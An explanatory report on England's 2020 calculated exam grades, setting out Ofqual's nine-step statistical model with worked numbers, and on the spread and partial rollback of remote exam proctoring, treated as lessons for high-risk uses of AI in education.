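# Lessons from the 2020 UK Exam Grades and Remote Exam Proctoring for High-Risk Educational AI

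## What happened: the 2020 exam grades and the spread of remote proctoring

In March 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic closed England's schools to most pupils, and more than a million students never sat the national exams they had been preparing for. Ofqual, England's regulator of school exams and qualifications, designed a statistical model to set their grades, based mainly on each school's results in earlier years. Students received the first of those grades on 13 August, and Ofqual withdrew them four days later.

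Universities and professional licensing bodies instead kept their exams and moved them into candidates' homes. They bought software that monitors candidates through their own cameras and flags possible cheating.

### Exams, exam boards and university offers

Most students in England sit two sets of national exams. They take GCSEs at about 16 in a broad range of school subjects, graded from 9 (the highest) to 1. They take A levels at about 18, most of them in three subjects, graded from A* to E, with U for work that earns no grade.

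Four exam boards (AQA, OCR, Pearson and WJEC) write the papers and award the grades. Two students with an A in history may therefore have sat different papers, and a large part of Ofqual's work is making sure the two As are worth the same. According to Ofqual's *About GCSEs, AS and A levels*, the regulator decides which organisations may offer these qualifications and sets the rules for assessing them, but it does not regulate schools. Ofqual dates from 2010 and, according to its *About us*, is independent of government and reports directly to Parliament.

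Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the interim report published on A-level results day, reports 4.77 million GCSE entries from 951,279 students that summer, and 718,276 A-level entries from 274,567 students. An entry is one student in one subject, and most of the percentages from 2020 count entries, not people. A long programme of reform had just finished moving all these qualifications to a structure with the exams at the end of the course, so in March 2020 students had no exam marks that counted towards their grades. Some had completed coursework, but the boards had not yet checked the marking.

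A-level grades carry so much weight because universities usually make offers that depend on them. Students apply months before their exams through UCAS, a shared admissions service, and a university that wants a student usually makes a conditional offer, which promises a place if the student gets certain grades, such as AAB. The student accepts one offer as a firm choice and can hold a second as insurance. A student who needed AAB and got ABB has missed the condition by one grade. UCAS's *Making the right decision* advises checking whether the university has confirmed the place anyway and, if it has not, looking for another through Clearing, the late round in which universities fill their empty places. Popular courses may have none left by then, so one grade can determine where a student spends the next three or four years.

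### The 2020 grades, from March to August

In September 2020, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs in his *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that when ministers consulted the regulator in March, it advised them to hold the exams with candidates spaced apart, as the best way to get valid qualifications. It also set out alternatives and their risks. On 18 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced that the exams would not take place.

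The formal instruction followed on 31 March. In *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, Williamson (2020) directed Ofqual, where Collier was chief regulator, to take account of government policy, using a power in the 2009 Act that created Ofqual. The policy was that students should get "calculated results", which would start from their schools' judgement of their ability and draw on other evidence. Ofqual was to choose the method and ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Students could appeal on whether the process had used the right data and applied the method correctly, but not to overturn a teacher's judgement. Students who felt their grade was too low should be able to sit an exam once schools had reopened.

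Teachers then had to give every student in every subject a teacher-estimated grade and a place in a rank order from the strongest in the school to the weakest. The teacher-estimated grade was the grade the student would most likely have got in the exam. (Officially this was a "centre assessment grade", since exam boards call schools and colleges centres.) At least two members of staff, including the head of department, signed off each judgement, and the head of the school declared that the whole submission was correct. Ofqual told schools not to disclose the grades or ranks to students or parents, so that nobody could pressure the teachers. In early June schools sent the exam boards more than 5 million estimates and rank positions, many of them compiled by teachers with little access to their school buildings.

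The boards fed this into the 2020 grading model, officially called the Direct Centre Performance model. Roughly, the model predicted the spread of grades for each school in each subject from the school's earlier results, adjusted for the strength of the 2020 group, and then assigned those grades to students in rank order. Teacher-estimated grades directly influenced results only where a school had few students in the subject. Each student's result was called the calculated grade.

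Confidence was already low by the time the grades were ready. Scotland had published results from a similar exercise on 4 August and abandoned them a week later. The day before results day in England, ministers promised students a "triple lock". The BBC (2020) reported the next morning that students would receive the highest of their calculated grade, their result in a written exam in the autumn, and their mock exam mark, which the school would have to claim on appeal. Head teachers called the last-minute change a shambles and pointed out that schools had run their mocks in many different ways.

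A-level students got their calculated grades on Thursday 13 August. The national picture looked rather good, a little better than in 2019, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, called it a "robust set of grades". Ofqual's figures for England also show how far the calculated grades sat below what teachers had submitted:

| Share of A-level entries | A* | A or above | B or above | C or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
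| Results in 2019 | 7.7% | 25.2% | 51.1% | 75.5% |
| Teacher-estimated grades, 2020 | 13.9% | 37.7% | 64.9% | 87.0% |
| Calculated grades, 2020 | 8.9% | 27.6% | 53.8% | 78.0% |

News coverage that day focused on the gap between the last two rows. BBC's *A-levels* (2020) reported that 36% of entries in England were lower than teachers predicted and that 3% were down two grades. The 36% covers only entries that fell by exactly one grade. In the interim report's breakdown, 35.6% of entries fell by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, a total of 39.1%. Another 58.7% matched the teachers' estimate, and 2.2% went up.

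The share of students affected was larger than the share of grades lowered, because a student with three A levels had three chances to lose a grade. Student-level counts in Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), published that December, imply that about 184,000 of the 275,000 A-level students, or two in three, had at least one grade lower than the one their teachers had submitted.

On Saturday 15 August, Ofqual published the conditions for appeals based on mock exams, then suspended them within hours, while Williamson still insisted that the grades would stand. On Monday 17 August, Taylor (2020) announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* that every student would get the higher of their teacher-estimated grade and their calculated grade. He conceded that the approach had "caused real anguish and damaged public confidence", and apologised. The new rule also covered the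 GCSE results due on 20 August, so GCSE students never received a calculated grade that was lower than their school's estimate.

In the end, 97.8% of A-level entries received the teacher-estimated grade. The remaining 15,939 kept a calculated grade because it was the higher of the two. The share of entries graded A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019, and there were no exam results to show whether the students were that much better.

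Since results day, universities had been confirming and refusing places based on grades that had now been replaced. On 19 August UCAS (2020) published a first analysis of the 160,000 students whose grades had gone up. About 100,000 of them already had a place at their first choice. Around 15,000 had lost their first-choice place on results day but now met its conditions. Some universities had more qualified students than they could take, and Durham offered money and a choice of accommodation to those willing to wait a year.

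Collier stepped down as chief regulator on 25 August. Ofqual (2020) announced that she had decided new leadership would better oversee the next stage, and that Glenys Stacey, who had held the post from 2011 to 2016, would take over until December. Taylor stayed on as chair. Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, also stepped down on 28 August.

### Remote proctoring and its spread

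In an exam hall, an invigilator (a proctor, in American usage) checks candidates' identities and walks between the desks. Remote proctoring does the same job through the candidate's camera, microphone and computer. Companies were selling various forms of it to universities before the pandemic. *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* (The Christian Science Monitor, November 2020) describes a range from a plain video link with a human at the other end to software that looks for cheating by itself.

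With live proctoring, a person watches during the exam and can step in, which can be unnerving. Jennifer Buckley, an engineering professor at the University of Delaware, decided against one such service, ProctorU, after her students told her that proctors had interrupted exams and asked them to show that they weren't cheating. She and her assistants watched their students over Zoom instead. With recorded proctoring, the system stores the session so that staff can review it later rather than watching live. Automated proctoring adds software that analyses the images, sound and computer activity and flags anything its designers regard as suspicious. Products combine these forms, for instance by having software flag parts of a recording for a person to review.

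A flag marks possible misconduct, and the university then makes the decision about the student. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation article published in The Christian Science Monitor, Proctorio's chief executive, Mike Olsen, said that critics often misunderstand the tools, which flag behaviour to the university and do not directly identify cheaters.

Exam software collects data based on assumptions about how people cheat. *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022), a study of the software used for American law exams, lists the usual ones: a cheat will search the internet, open a file, or consult a phone, a book or another person. The software therefore generally blocks the internet and any program the examiner has not approved. It records sound to detect talking, and uses facial recognition to check that the right person sits the whole exam and does not keep looking away.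 Some services also require permission to read the files on the candidate's computer, monitor keystrokes and analyse biometrics, meaning body measurements such as the geometry of a face. The software usually runs on the candidate's own computer, in the candidate's own room.

The university or licensing body, not the candidate, chooses the proctoring product and many of its settings. ProctorU's chief executive, Scott McFarland, said that schools own the data and decide what the company collects and how long it keeps it. Medical and legal licensing exams also moved to this kind of software, and the best count of its use is in law. Burgess and colleagues checked the websites of the top 180 American law schools, wrote to administrators where these were unclear, and did the same for every state's bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise. Four products accounted for over 93% of the law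 schools and all of the state bar exams held remotely. Of the 180 schools, 99, or 55%, used one of these products, Examplify. The survey counted which software each school used, so it does not give the number of exams monitored by camera.

The speed at which remote proctoring spread is harder to measure because the companies hold the numbers. Proctorio reported in 2020 that it was proctoring more than five times as many exams as the year before. The company had an incentive to advertise this figure, but an increase of roughly that size is plausible, since by UNICEF's count more than 90% of countries introduced some form of remote learning that year.

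Students objected almost at once, with mixed results. They organised petitions at dozens of universities in the United States and Canada. Patrick Sullivan, a second-year student at the University of Massachusetts, Lowell, started one after a mathematics professor asked him to install Respondus. It drew 1,200 signatures, and the university announced that professors could not require the software. Students at the University of Queensland in Australia asked, without success, for staff to check their identity instead of having ProctorU scan their ID and faces. In India, the Supreme Court cancelled a remotely proctored admissions exam for the National Law School of India University in September 2020, after a parent and a former university official argued that it was unfair to applicants without fast internet or a good enough computer. No single authority had imposed remote proctoring, so it was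 never withdrawn everywhere at once, as the grades were.

The two cases belong together because both used indirect evidence to make serious decisions about individuals. A calculated grade drew on the results of earlier students at the same school, and a proctoring flag may come from a glance away from the screen or a voice in the next room. A university place or a licence to practise could depend on either. The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as "high-risk" if its use is on a list of those needing special safeguards, and the list includes several uses in education.

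## Deciding what the system is for, and whether to automate at all

Before anyone writes a formula or signs a software contract, somebody has to decide what the system is for and whether something simpler would work. Ministers settled most of this for the 2020 grades within two weeks in March. Each university and licensing body made its own decision about remote proctoring, and two large ones have since reversed theirs.

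### What ministers asked for

Williamson began his direction to Ofqual of 31 March 2020 by saying that students needed results that summer so that they could move on to further study or a job. He had considered postponing the exams but decided against it, because nobody knew when it would be safe to hold them and a delay would extend the disruption into the next school year.

Two instructions then shaped Ofqual's approach. It should be "standardised across centres", so that an A from a generous school would mean the same as an A from a strict one, and it should keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years.

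Both of these aims concern groups. If someone had randomly shuffled the finished grades among the students within each school, every school's total and the national distribution would have stayed the same. Both instructions would still have been fully met, even though most students would have had somebody else's grade.

Ofqual added the missing aim. Ofqual (2020) accepted the direction to standardise in its reply of 15 April, then consulted on five aims of its own. The first was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. The others were a common approach for as many students as possible, protection for all students against systematic disadvantage, a process the exam boards could deliver on time and, as the lowest priority, a method that was easy to explain. In the consultation, 89% of respondents agreed.

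Ofqual expected these aims to conflict. It recognised that under-grading a large share of students would do far more harm than over-grading them, which was a reason to be generous. It weighed this against the minister's instruction on the grade distribution and fairness to students in earlier and later years. It chose to hold national results broadly steady and to be lenient in smaller design choices.

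A hearing recorded in the Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020) later showed how sharply the aims conflicted. Taylor asked MPs to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them slip up on the day and get a B. Without exams, the model had to choose which 200 would get a B. Taken literally, Ofqual's first aim gives all 1,000 an A, since that is each student's most likely grade, while the instruction on the distribution allows only 800. Anybody could have worked through this example in April. Julie Swan, an Ofqual director, told the MPs that a paper of 1 May had warned ministers of the risk of widespread dissatisfaction with the grades, but the aims did not change.

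### Why Ofqual would not use teachers' estimates as they stood

Teachers are the obvious source for a student's most likely grade, but Ofqual objected that their estimates were too high, and by uneven amounts. Unadjusted, the estimates would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9% and the share at A or above by 12.5 percentage points. Between 2018 and 2019, the share at A or above had changed by one point.

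Teachers could overestimate grades without being dishonest. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how each student would do on a good day. Across several hundred thousand students, such predictions add up to better national results than any exam has produced. Earlier research had found the same tendency, with roughly a third of teachers' estimates too high, half correct and a sixth too low. In one set of 332,300 GCSE English entries from 2011, teachers' estimates would have put 77% of students at grade C or above, about 40,000 more students than the 65% who achieved it.

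Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of students more than their predicted grades. A teacher who predicts A*, A, B, C, D and E for six students who then get A, B, C, D, E and U has ranked them correctly despite getting every grade wrong. Studies had found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' estimates and actual grades (1 would be a perfect correlation), and Ofqual concluded that it could keep the teachers' order and replace their grades.

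This was reasonable, though the evidence was weaker than it looks. Most of the studies concerned predictions for university applications, which teachers make for a different purpose. There were also signs that, since the recent reforms, teachers had become worse at ranking A-level students, who had the most to lose. A correlation of 0.8 also leaves many pairs of students in the wrong order, yet the design treated each school's rank order as exactly right.

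Ofqual's stronger argument is about fairness between schools, and what happened after the reversal supports it. Swan told the Education Committee that, once the teacher-estimated grades stood, some schools complained that they had kept their estimates in line with past results while neighbouring schools had been more optimistic. Their students were now competing with those schools' students for the same university places.

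### One adjustment for the country, for each school, or for each student

Having decided to adjust the estimates, Ofqual considered three levels at which to do it.

The simplest option was to lower everyone's estimates by the same amount until the national totals looked like those of 2019. Students at the most optimistic schools would have kept much of their advantage, and students at cautious schools would have been marked down because other schools were optimistic. A variant assumed that students with the same earlier results make the same progress at every school, which is not true.

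At the other extreme, a model could predict each student's grade from that student's results in earlier national exams. Those results correlate with A-level results at between 0.57 and 0.71, so they account for at most about half of the variation in grades. Ofqual judged this strong enough to describe groups but too weak to decide an individual's result. The approach would also have overridden the teachers' rankings, and Ofqual thought it might amount to profiling, because a student's grade would depend purely on historical data.

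That left the middle level, an adjustment for each school in each subject, which became the 2020 grading model. It accounted for differences in how generously schools graded and, by using teachers' rankings of their students, kept some human judgement about individuals.

The profiling objection still applies at the middle level. A student's own past no longer fixed the grade, but the results of earlier students at the same school limited which grades were available. A student much stronger than any of those predecessors could be ranked first and still not get an A* because none was available. Ofqual could defend the middle level as the best of three statistical options, but all three assumed that a calculation would set the grades.

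### The alternatives to a model

Swan told MPs that Ofqual's first choice was to hold a normal exam series with an extra set of papers, so that a student who fell ill would still sit at least one paper in each subject. Its second choice was to delay the exams, and its third was to calculate grades. The advice of 16 March described moderating teachers' estimates fairly as "challenging, if not impossible". Two days later Williamson cancelled the exams, and Taylor said he did so without consulting Ofqual further. BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support* reports the Department for Education's reply that cancellation was a "necessary step" against the virus. That seems reasonable given what was known in March, although Germany did hold exams, against strong resistance by Taylor's account.

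Another option on Ofqual's list was a teacher certificate, which would have reported a school's judgement of each student without presenting it as an A level. Universities could then have decided how to use it. Taylor came to think this option deserved more attention, since the purpose was to get students to their next place and not necessarily to award grades. His lesson for anyone who cannot replicate normal exam grades was "do not pretend you can".

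Exam boards could also have kept the statistical model but used it for a different purpose. They could have used its predictions to find implausible estimates and sent those back to the schools with a request for evidence. Or they could have let the model raise grades automatically but lowered a grade only after a person had reviewed the case. Ofqual's comparison of approaches covers neither option.

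There may have been time to review the largest downgrades individually, since schools had submitted everything by mid-June, two months before results day. At A level the model lowered about 281,000 entries, far too many to examine one by one, but only 3.5% of entries, some 25,000, fell by two grades or more. Swan mentioned that students and schools challenge the marking of about 60,000 A-level scripts in a normal year, so the exam system was used to handling that many cases. GCSEs had more than six times as many entries and would have added many more cases, so a threshold for review would have been unavoidable.

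Ofqual estimated that about 0.2% of grades were anomalous, and found likely cases by looking for a single student whose estimate stood out at a school that was not otherwise inflating its estimates. Taylor told the Education Committee that, according to clear legal advice, adding rules to the model to fix such cases would have meant making arbitrary judgements, so a human had to decide and an appeal was the way to involve one. Asking the school for its evidence in July would also have involved a human, but before the student lost a university place.

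There are two real objections to human moderation. The first is that Taylor doubted anyone could turn highly variable evidence, gathered in different circumstances, into trustworthy grades. When exam boards check teachers' marking of coursework, they have the work in front of them, but in 2020 they would have had a mix of mocks and homework. The other is that moderation was hard to combine with the minister's second aim, a fixed distribution of grades, because schools would have successfully defended many of their estimates and national results would have risen. That is a reason to examine the aim as well as the moderation.

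The direction gave students a right of appeal over whether the process had been followed correctly, and an exam as soon as possible after schools reopened. Taylor later explained that the policy assumed a disappointed student could sit the exam in the autumn and still take up a university place. The safeguard failed, he said, because schools stayed closed for longer than expected and nobody arranged late entry. He told MPs that by July it was clear the autumn exams were not a reasonable alternative.

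Taylor also argued that a "better" algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, and pointed out that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had all withdrawn similar models. He had an interest in that conclusion, since Ofqual designed England's algorithm. Still, the failure of all four models is decent evidence against lowering grades by statistics and leaving corrections until afterwards, though it is not evidence for or against sending doubtful estimates back to schools.

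### What happened when teachers decided, in 2021

The following year England tried roughly what Ofqual had refused to do in 2020. The Department for Education's *Direction issued to Ofqual* (2021), sent on 23 February, called for teacher-assessed grades based on a range of evidence. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2021 student-level equalities analysis*, the 2020 estimates used students' learning up to March to predict their results in an exam that never took place, whereas the 2021 grades reflected how much students had learned of what their schools had taught them. The exam boards checked the schools' grading, but no model recalculated the grades.

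Grades rose again in 2021. TeachingTimes' *Summer 2021 Results Analysis and Quality Assurance* puts the share of A-level entries graded A or A* across England, Wales and Northern Ireland at nearly 45%, up from 38% in 2020 and 25% in 2019. At GCSE, the share at grade 7 and above rose by a further 2.7 percentage points, according to results slides from JCQ (2021), the exam boards' joint council. Ofqual had correctly predicted grade inflation, and asking for evidence did not prevent it.

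The effect on gaps between groups is less clear. FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2021 Ofqual's equalities analysis* (2021) reported that, allowing for prior attainment, the gap between fee-paying independent schools and state-funded academies widened by 5.1 percentage points at grade A and above between 2019 and 2021. Over the same period, the A-level gap for students eligible for free school meals, a common marker of low family income, widened by 1.42 points, according to Schools Week. At GCSE, FFT Education Datalab reported, those students fell a further 0.12 of a grade behind others with the same prior attainment. Most other gaps barely changed.

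Ofqual could not tell how much of these changes came from lost learning and how much from teachers' grading. Independent schools may have taught more during the lockdowns or graded more generously, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

When exams returned in summer 2022, Ofqual aimed for results about midway between those of 2019 and 2021, and it brought them back close to the 2019 level in 2023. In *Student-level equalities analysis for GCSE, A level and VTQ*, Lee, Rama and Johnson (2022) measured how the gaps changed again in 2022, and they too warned that their method could not attribute causes. The 2021 grades had led to two summers of falling results and probably to some unfairness between schools. But they stood, and no student that year had a grade lowered by a calculation.

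### What remote proctoring is for

When exam halls closed in 2020, institutions needed a way to assess people at a distance. Watching them through a camera was only one option, but the need for remote proctoring seemed too obvious to write down. Once the halls reopened, the need for remote assessment shrank, and buyers had to justify proctoring on other grounds, such as convenience, cost or access for people who live far from a hall.

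One alternative is to change the exam so that it needs less monitoring. An open-book exam permits much of what exam software is meant to prevent, such as opening a file or looking something up in a book. However, a student could still have another person, or now a chatbot, write the whole answer. An oral exam makes that much harder, but ten minutes each for 300 students takes 50 hours of staff time, not counting the work of checking that different examiners are equally strict. Oral exams are manageable for a lecturer with 30 students, but probably not for a licensing body that has to hold thousands of candidates in dozens of countries to one standard. For such a body, the realistic alternative is a test centre.

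Two of these bodies have now gone back to exam centres. The first is ACCA, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants. Press reports such as City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* said ACCA was halting remote exams because AI tools had made them too difficult to police. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* instead cites concern about the security of remote exams "as technology evolves", and does not mention AI by name. Since March 2026 ACCA has held its scheduled exams in centres, but candidates in countries without a centre can still sit them remotely, and one diploma remains remote everywhere. Most ACCA students were already using centres before the change.

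The second is the Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT, the main admission test for American law schools. It stopped online testing in mainland China after the October 2025 test. Susan Krinsky, the council's head of operations, explained in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China* that it did so because companies there were selling cheating services more and more aggressively. In February 2026 she announced that almost everyone would take the test in a centre from August.

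Krinsky's *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* gives security as the main reason, along with two others. Most of the people whose test broke down before they could finish it were testing remotely. Remote candidates, about 40% of the total, also accounted for the majority of score holds, in which the council delays a result while it investigates possible misconduct. A remote candidate was therefore at least one and a half times as likely to have a score held as someone in a centre. The figures don't show whether this reflects more cheating at home or more honest behaviour that looks suspicious on camera. In either case, a hold delays the result of an honest candidate waiting to apply to law school. The LSAT's remote sessions also had live proctors, so the council was not simply abandoning unattended software.

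Krinsky conceded that test centres are "not a panacea", and they are a burden for people who live far from one. In PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, ACCA students complained that Northern Ireland had a single centre and Devon and Cornwall had none, and one reported a 280-mile round trip. The Law School Admission Council kept remote testing, with a human proctor watching live, for people who need it. Under the rules in Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, candidates can apply to test at home if they live more than 180 miles or three hours' travel from a centre, or if they have a medical need that a centre can't meet. The ACCA student, at 140 miles each way, would not qualify on distance but might on travel time.

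## Calculating a grade: the 2020 model worked through with numbers

Ofqual needed a way to adjust grades for each school in each subject that four exam boards could apply consistently. Its interim report sets out the procedure in nine steps and works through them for an example school. The binding version is in the *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020*, the rules Ofqual issued to the boards, which cover more of the exceptions. The model was a fixed series of calculations with no machine learning, and anyone with the right data could do most of them for one school on a calculator.

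The example school has 35 students taking an A level in 2020. Their teachers have ranked them from 1 to 35 and estimated a grade for each. With an entry this large, the model uses the ranking and not the estimates.

### Predicting the school's grades

Step 1 takes the school's past results in the subject. From 2017 to 2019, 89 of its students took this A level. Of these, 6 got an A*, 11 an A, 21 a B, 28 a C, 13 a D, 6 an E and 4 a U. The model uses cumulative shares, the percentage of students who got each grade or better. At this school, 6.7% got an A* and 19.1% got an A or better. Ofqual labels these past shares c.

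Step 2 builds a national table linking prior attainment to grades in the subject. Prior attainment is a student's average GCSE score for A levels, and the result of national tests taken at age 11 for GCSEs. The boards set cut-offs that divided past students nationally into ten equal bands, then counted the grades students in each band got. In Ofqual's example table, 36.1% of the top band got an A* and 78.6% got an A or better. In the third band, the figures were 2.8% and 23.0%.

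Step 3 applies that table to the school's past students. The boards could match 85 of them to their GCSE results, and ten of those were in the third band. At national rates, those ten would have earned 0.3 of an A* between them. Adding up all the bands gives a prediction of 4.4 A*s among the 85 students, or 5.2%, which Ofqual calls p. Step 4 does the same for the 2020 group, 31 of whom had GCSE records, and gives a prediction of 2.0 A*s, or 6.5%, which is q.

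Both p and q assume that the school's students make average progress, so neither is a forecast for the school itself. At the example school, 74.2% of past students got a C or better, above the 62.6% predicted from their GCSEs. The model therefore uses only the difference, q - p, which measures how much stronger or weaker the 2020 group is than earlier groups.

Step 5 decides how far to trust that difference. If the boards can match only a few students to their GCSE results, those few may not represent the group. The match rate r is the share of students with records, either in the past groups or in the 2020 group, whichever is lower. Here it is 31 out of 35, or 0.89. Step 6 then combines everything into a predicted share P for each grade:

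P = c + r × (q - p)

At A*, that is 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 - 5.2), or 7.9%. If no students were matched, r would be zero and the school would get its past distribution again.

| Share of students at each grade or better | A* | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c: the school's results, 2017–2019 | 6.7% | 19.1% | 42.7% | 74.2% | 88.8% | 95.5% |
| p: past students at national rates | 5.2% | 18.8% | 38.3% | 62.6% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
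| q: 2020 students at national rates | 6.5% | 22.5% | 43.7% | 68.1% | 88.0% | 97.5% |
| P: predicted shares for 2020 | 7.9% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 92.3% | 96.9% |
| Number of the 35 students at that grade or better | 3 | 8 | 17 | 28 | 32 | 34 |

Ofqual's example has a few slips. It gives the number of past students as 89 in one place and 91 in another, and it calculates P at grade A using 19.7% for c and 22.2% for q. With the figures in the table, P at grade A would be 22.4% instead of 22.7%, which would not change any student's grade.

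### Improving schools and schools that beat the average

Pooling three years of results hides any trend. If a department's share of A grades or better had risen from 10% to 20% to 30%, the model would start from about 20%. Paulden counted this among six faults in the model in *A cutting re-mark*, an October 2020 article in the Royal Statistical Society's magazine. He was a governor of a specialist maths school at the time, so he had an interest in how the model treated successful schools, but this criticism follows from the formula.

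Paulden's objection to q - p is harder to assess. He imagines a school whose students average a C at A level when their GCSE results would predict a D. Its 2020 group is a full grade stronger than usual, so it should average a B, but the model predicts about a third of a grade less. He attributes the shortfall to measuring the change in the group using national rates of progress instead of the school's own.

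However, the formula alone does not imply lower grades at schools whose students make unusually good progress, although FFT Education Datalab warned the day after A-level results that the adjustment would have this effect. If the 2020 group resembles earlier groups, q equals p and the school keeps its whole advantage, because c already contains it. Even when the group changes, adding q - p preserves the school's average advantage as long as every student has a GCSE record and no share passes 100%. When a share did pass 100%, the rules required the boards to cut it back to 100%, and the excess was lost. This is probably how Paulden's school loses most of its third of a grade. The adjustment also puts the improvement in the wrong part of the scale, giving too few top grades. The fault therefore mainly hurt schools that combined unusual progress with an unusual year group.

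### From shares to students

Step 7 turns the predicted shares into grades by going down the teachers' ranking. A student ranked R out of n gets the highest grade whose share P is at least (R - 0.5)/n. The third student in the example is at 2.5/35, or 7.1%, within the 7.9% for an A*. The fourth, at 10.0%, is outside it and gets an A. Subtracting 0.5 rounds to the nearest whole student. Here 7.9% of 35 is 2.8 students, so three get an A*.

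By the same rule, the lowest-ranked student, at 34.5/35 or 98.6%, gets a U because the predicted share at E or better is only 96.9%. More generally, the lowest-ranked student got a U whenever the predicted share of Us came to more than half a student.

This could happen at schools where nobody had failed in years. FFT Education Datalab published figures from a real school with 27 students in one subject and no U grades from 2017 to 2019. Its 2020 group had weaker prior attainment, so the model cut the predicted A* share from 12.5% to 5.71% and predicted that 2.30% would get a U. In a group of 27, that is about 0.6 of a student, which was rounded up to one, so the lowest-ranked student got a U. The calculation involved no judgement that this student's work deserved to fail.

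### Imputed marks and national cut-scores

Thousands of separate school predictions might not add up to the national result Ofqual wanted. The last two steps correct for this by moving some students across a grade boundary, so the boards needed a way to choose which students to move.

Step 8 gives every student an imputed mark, which is a calculated number and not a score for any work. Each grade covers 100 marks, with A* starting at 600, A at 500, B at 400 and so on down. Where a student falls within the grade depends on the student's rank and the school's predicted shares:

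mark = 100 × (k + (P for the student's grade - (R - 0.5)/n) / (P for the student's grade - P for the grade above))

Here k is the number of the grade, from 0 for U to 6 for A*. The last term is zero for an A* because there is no grade above it.

Student 17 in the example is the last to get a B. The student's position is 16.5/35, or 47.1%, and the predicted share at B or better is 47.5%. The student's mark is about 401, just above the B boundary. Student 18, the first to get a C, has about 392.

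In step 9 the boards combined the imputed marks from schools nationwide into a single list for each subject, using only students with matched prior attainment. They then set the cut-score for each grade so that results came as close as possible to the national prediction for that subject, which was also based on prior attainment. These final cut-scores determined each student's calculated grade. If the cut-score for a B was 405, student 17 would drop to a C. If it was 390, student 18 would rise to a B.

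Exam boards do something similar when they set grade boundaries in a normal year, but they use marks that reflect what students wrote. Here a mark of 401 measures how close the school came to being allotted one fewer B. Student 17 was vulnerable because 47.5% of 35 is 16.6, which only just rounds up to 17.

### The best student at a school with no A*s

Suppose the same school's six A* students from the past three years had got As instead, leaving it with no A*s. Everything else stays the same, including a 2020 group that is stronger than usual. The past share c at A* is zero, so P is 0.89 × (6.5 - 5.2), or 1.2%. The top-ranked student is at 0.5/35, or 1.4%. That is outside the A* share, so the student gets an A, whatever grade the teachers estimated.

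This student's imputed mark is about 599, so the national adjustment could still have led to an A* if it had set the cut-score slightly below 600. But that would have depended on how marks were distributed across the whole country, not on anything to do with the student.

A single A* in the school's past might not have been enough either. If the 2020 group had been no stronger than earlier ones, one A* among 89 past students would have given a share of 1.1%, short of 1.4%, so the school would have needed two.

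An outlier student's own GCSEs could not have made much difference either. In the example table, only 36.1% of students in the top band get an A*, so one such student adds at most 0.36 of an A* to the school's prediction, and the rounding rule requires half. A school with no A*s in its record and a single brilliant student therefore could not reach an A* at step 7 unless the rest of the group was also stronger than usual. None of the nine steps identified such students, and the rules dealt with them only on appeal, after the results were out.

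The Economics Observatory pointed out that one student's GCSE results could also lower a classmate's A-level grade. In Ofqual's original example, four of the 2020 students are in the top GCSE band. If one of them were in the third band instead and the teachers' ranking stayed the same, the predicted A* share would fall from 7.9% to 6.9%. The third-ranked student needs a share of 7.1% to get an A*, so they would drop to an A.

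### The small-class rule

A prediction based on a handful of past students is nearly worthless, so the model gave weight to teacher-estimated grades where a school had few students in a subject. It measured how few with a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers. For n students in 2020 and m students in all the past years the model used, the harmonic mean is:

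H = 1 / (0.5/n + 0.5/m)

H can never exceed twice the smaller of the two numbers, so a school with three students in 2020 counted as small however many it had entered before. A school with 30 students in 2020 but hardly any past results also counted as small.

Ofqual set two thresholds for H, 5 and 15. Below 5, every student got the teacher-estimated grade. Above 15, the estimates had no weight. In between, the weight on the estimates was (15 - H)/10, which falls steadily from 100% to zero as H rises.

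Suppose a school had 8 students in 2020 and 20 in the past three years. H is 11.4, so the teachers' estimates get about 36% of the weight. If the teachers estimated that five of the eight would get an A or better, and the model allotted the school two, the blend is 0.36 × 5 + 0.64 × 2 = 3.1, so three students get an A or better. The interim report blends the teachers' estimates with the predicted shares P. The binding rules differ slightly, blending the estimates with the grades that result from applying the national cut-scores.

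| Students in 2020 | Students in the past three years | H | Weight on teacher-estimated grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 3 | 90 | 5.8 | 92% |
| 30 | 4 | 7.1 | 79% |
| 5 | 15 | 7.5 | 75% |
| 8 | 20 | 11.4 | 36% |
| 10 | 30 | 15.0 | 0% |

The upper threshold of 15 applies to H, not to class size. For an A level with a steady entry and three years of results, H is one and a half times the yearly entry, so a school that entered ten students every year had an H of 15, and its teachers' estimates had no effect.

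Ofqual considered a smoother alternative, which gave the estimates a weight of 6/(H + 6). That weight shrinks as the entry grows but never reaches zero, and Ofqual rejected it because the estimates would still have had a noticeable effect in fairly large schools. At the example school with 35 students, their weight would have been about 11%. In the version of that school with no past A*s, if the teachers had estimated two A*s, the blended share would have been 1.6%, just enough for the top student to get an A* at step 7. The alternative would also have raised grades somewhat nearly everywhere, since most schools' estimates were optimistic.

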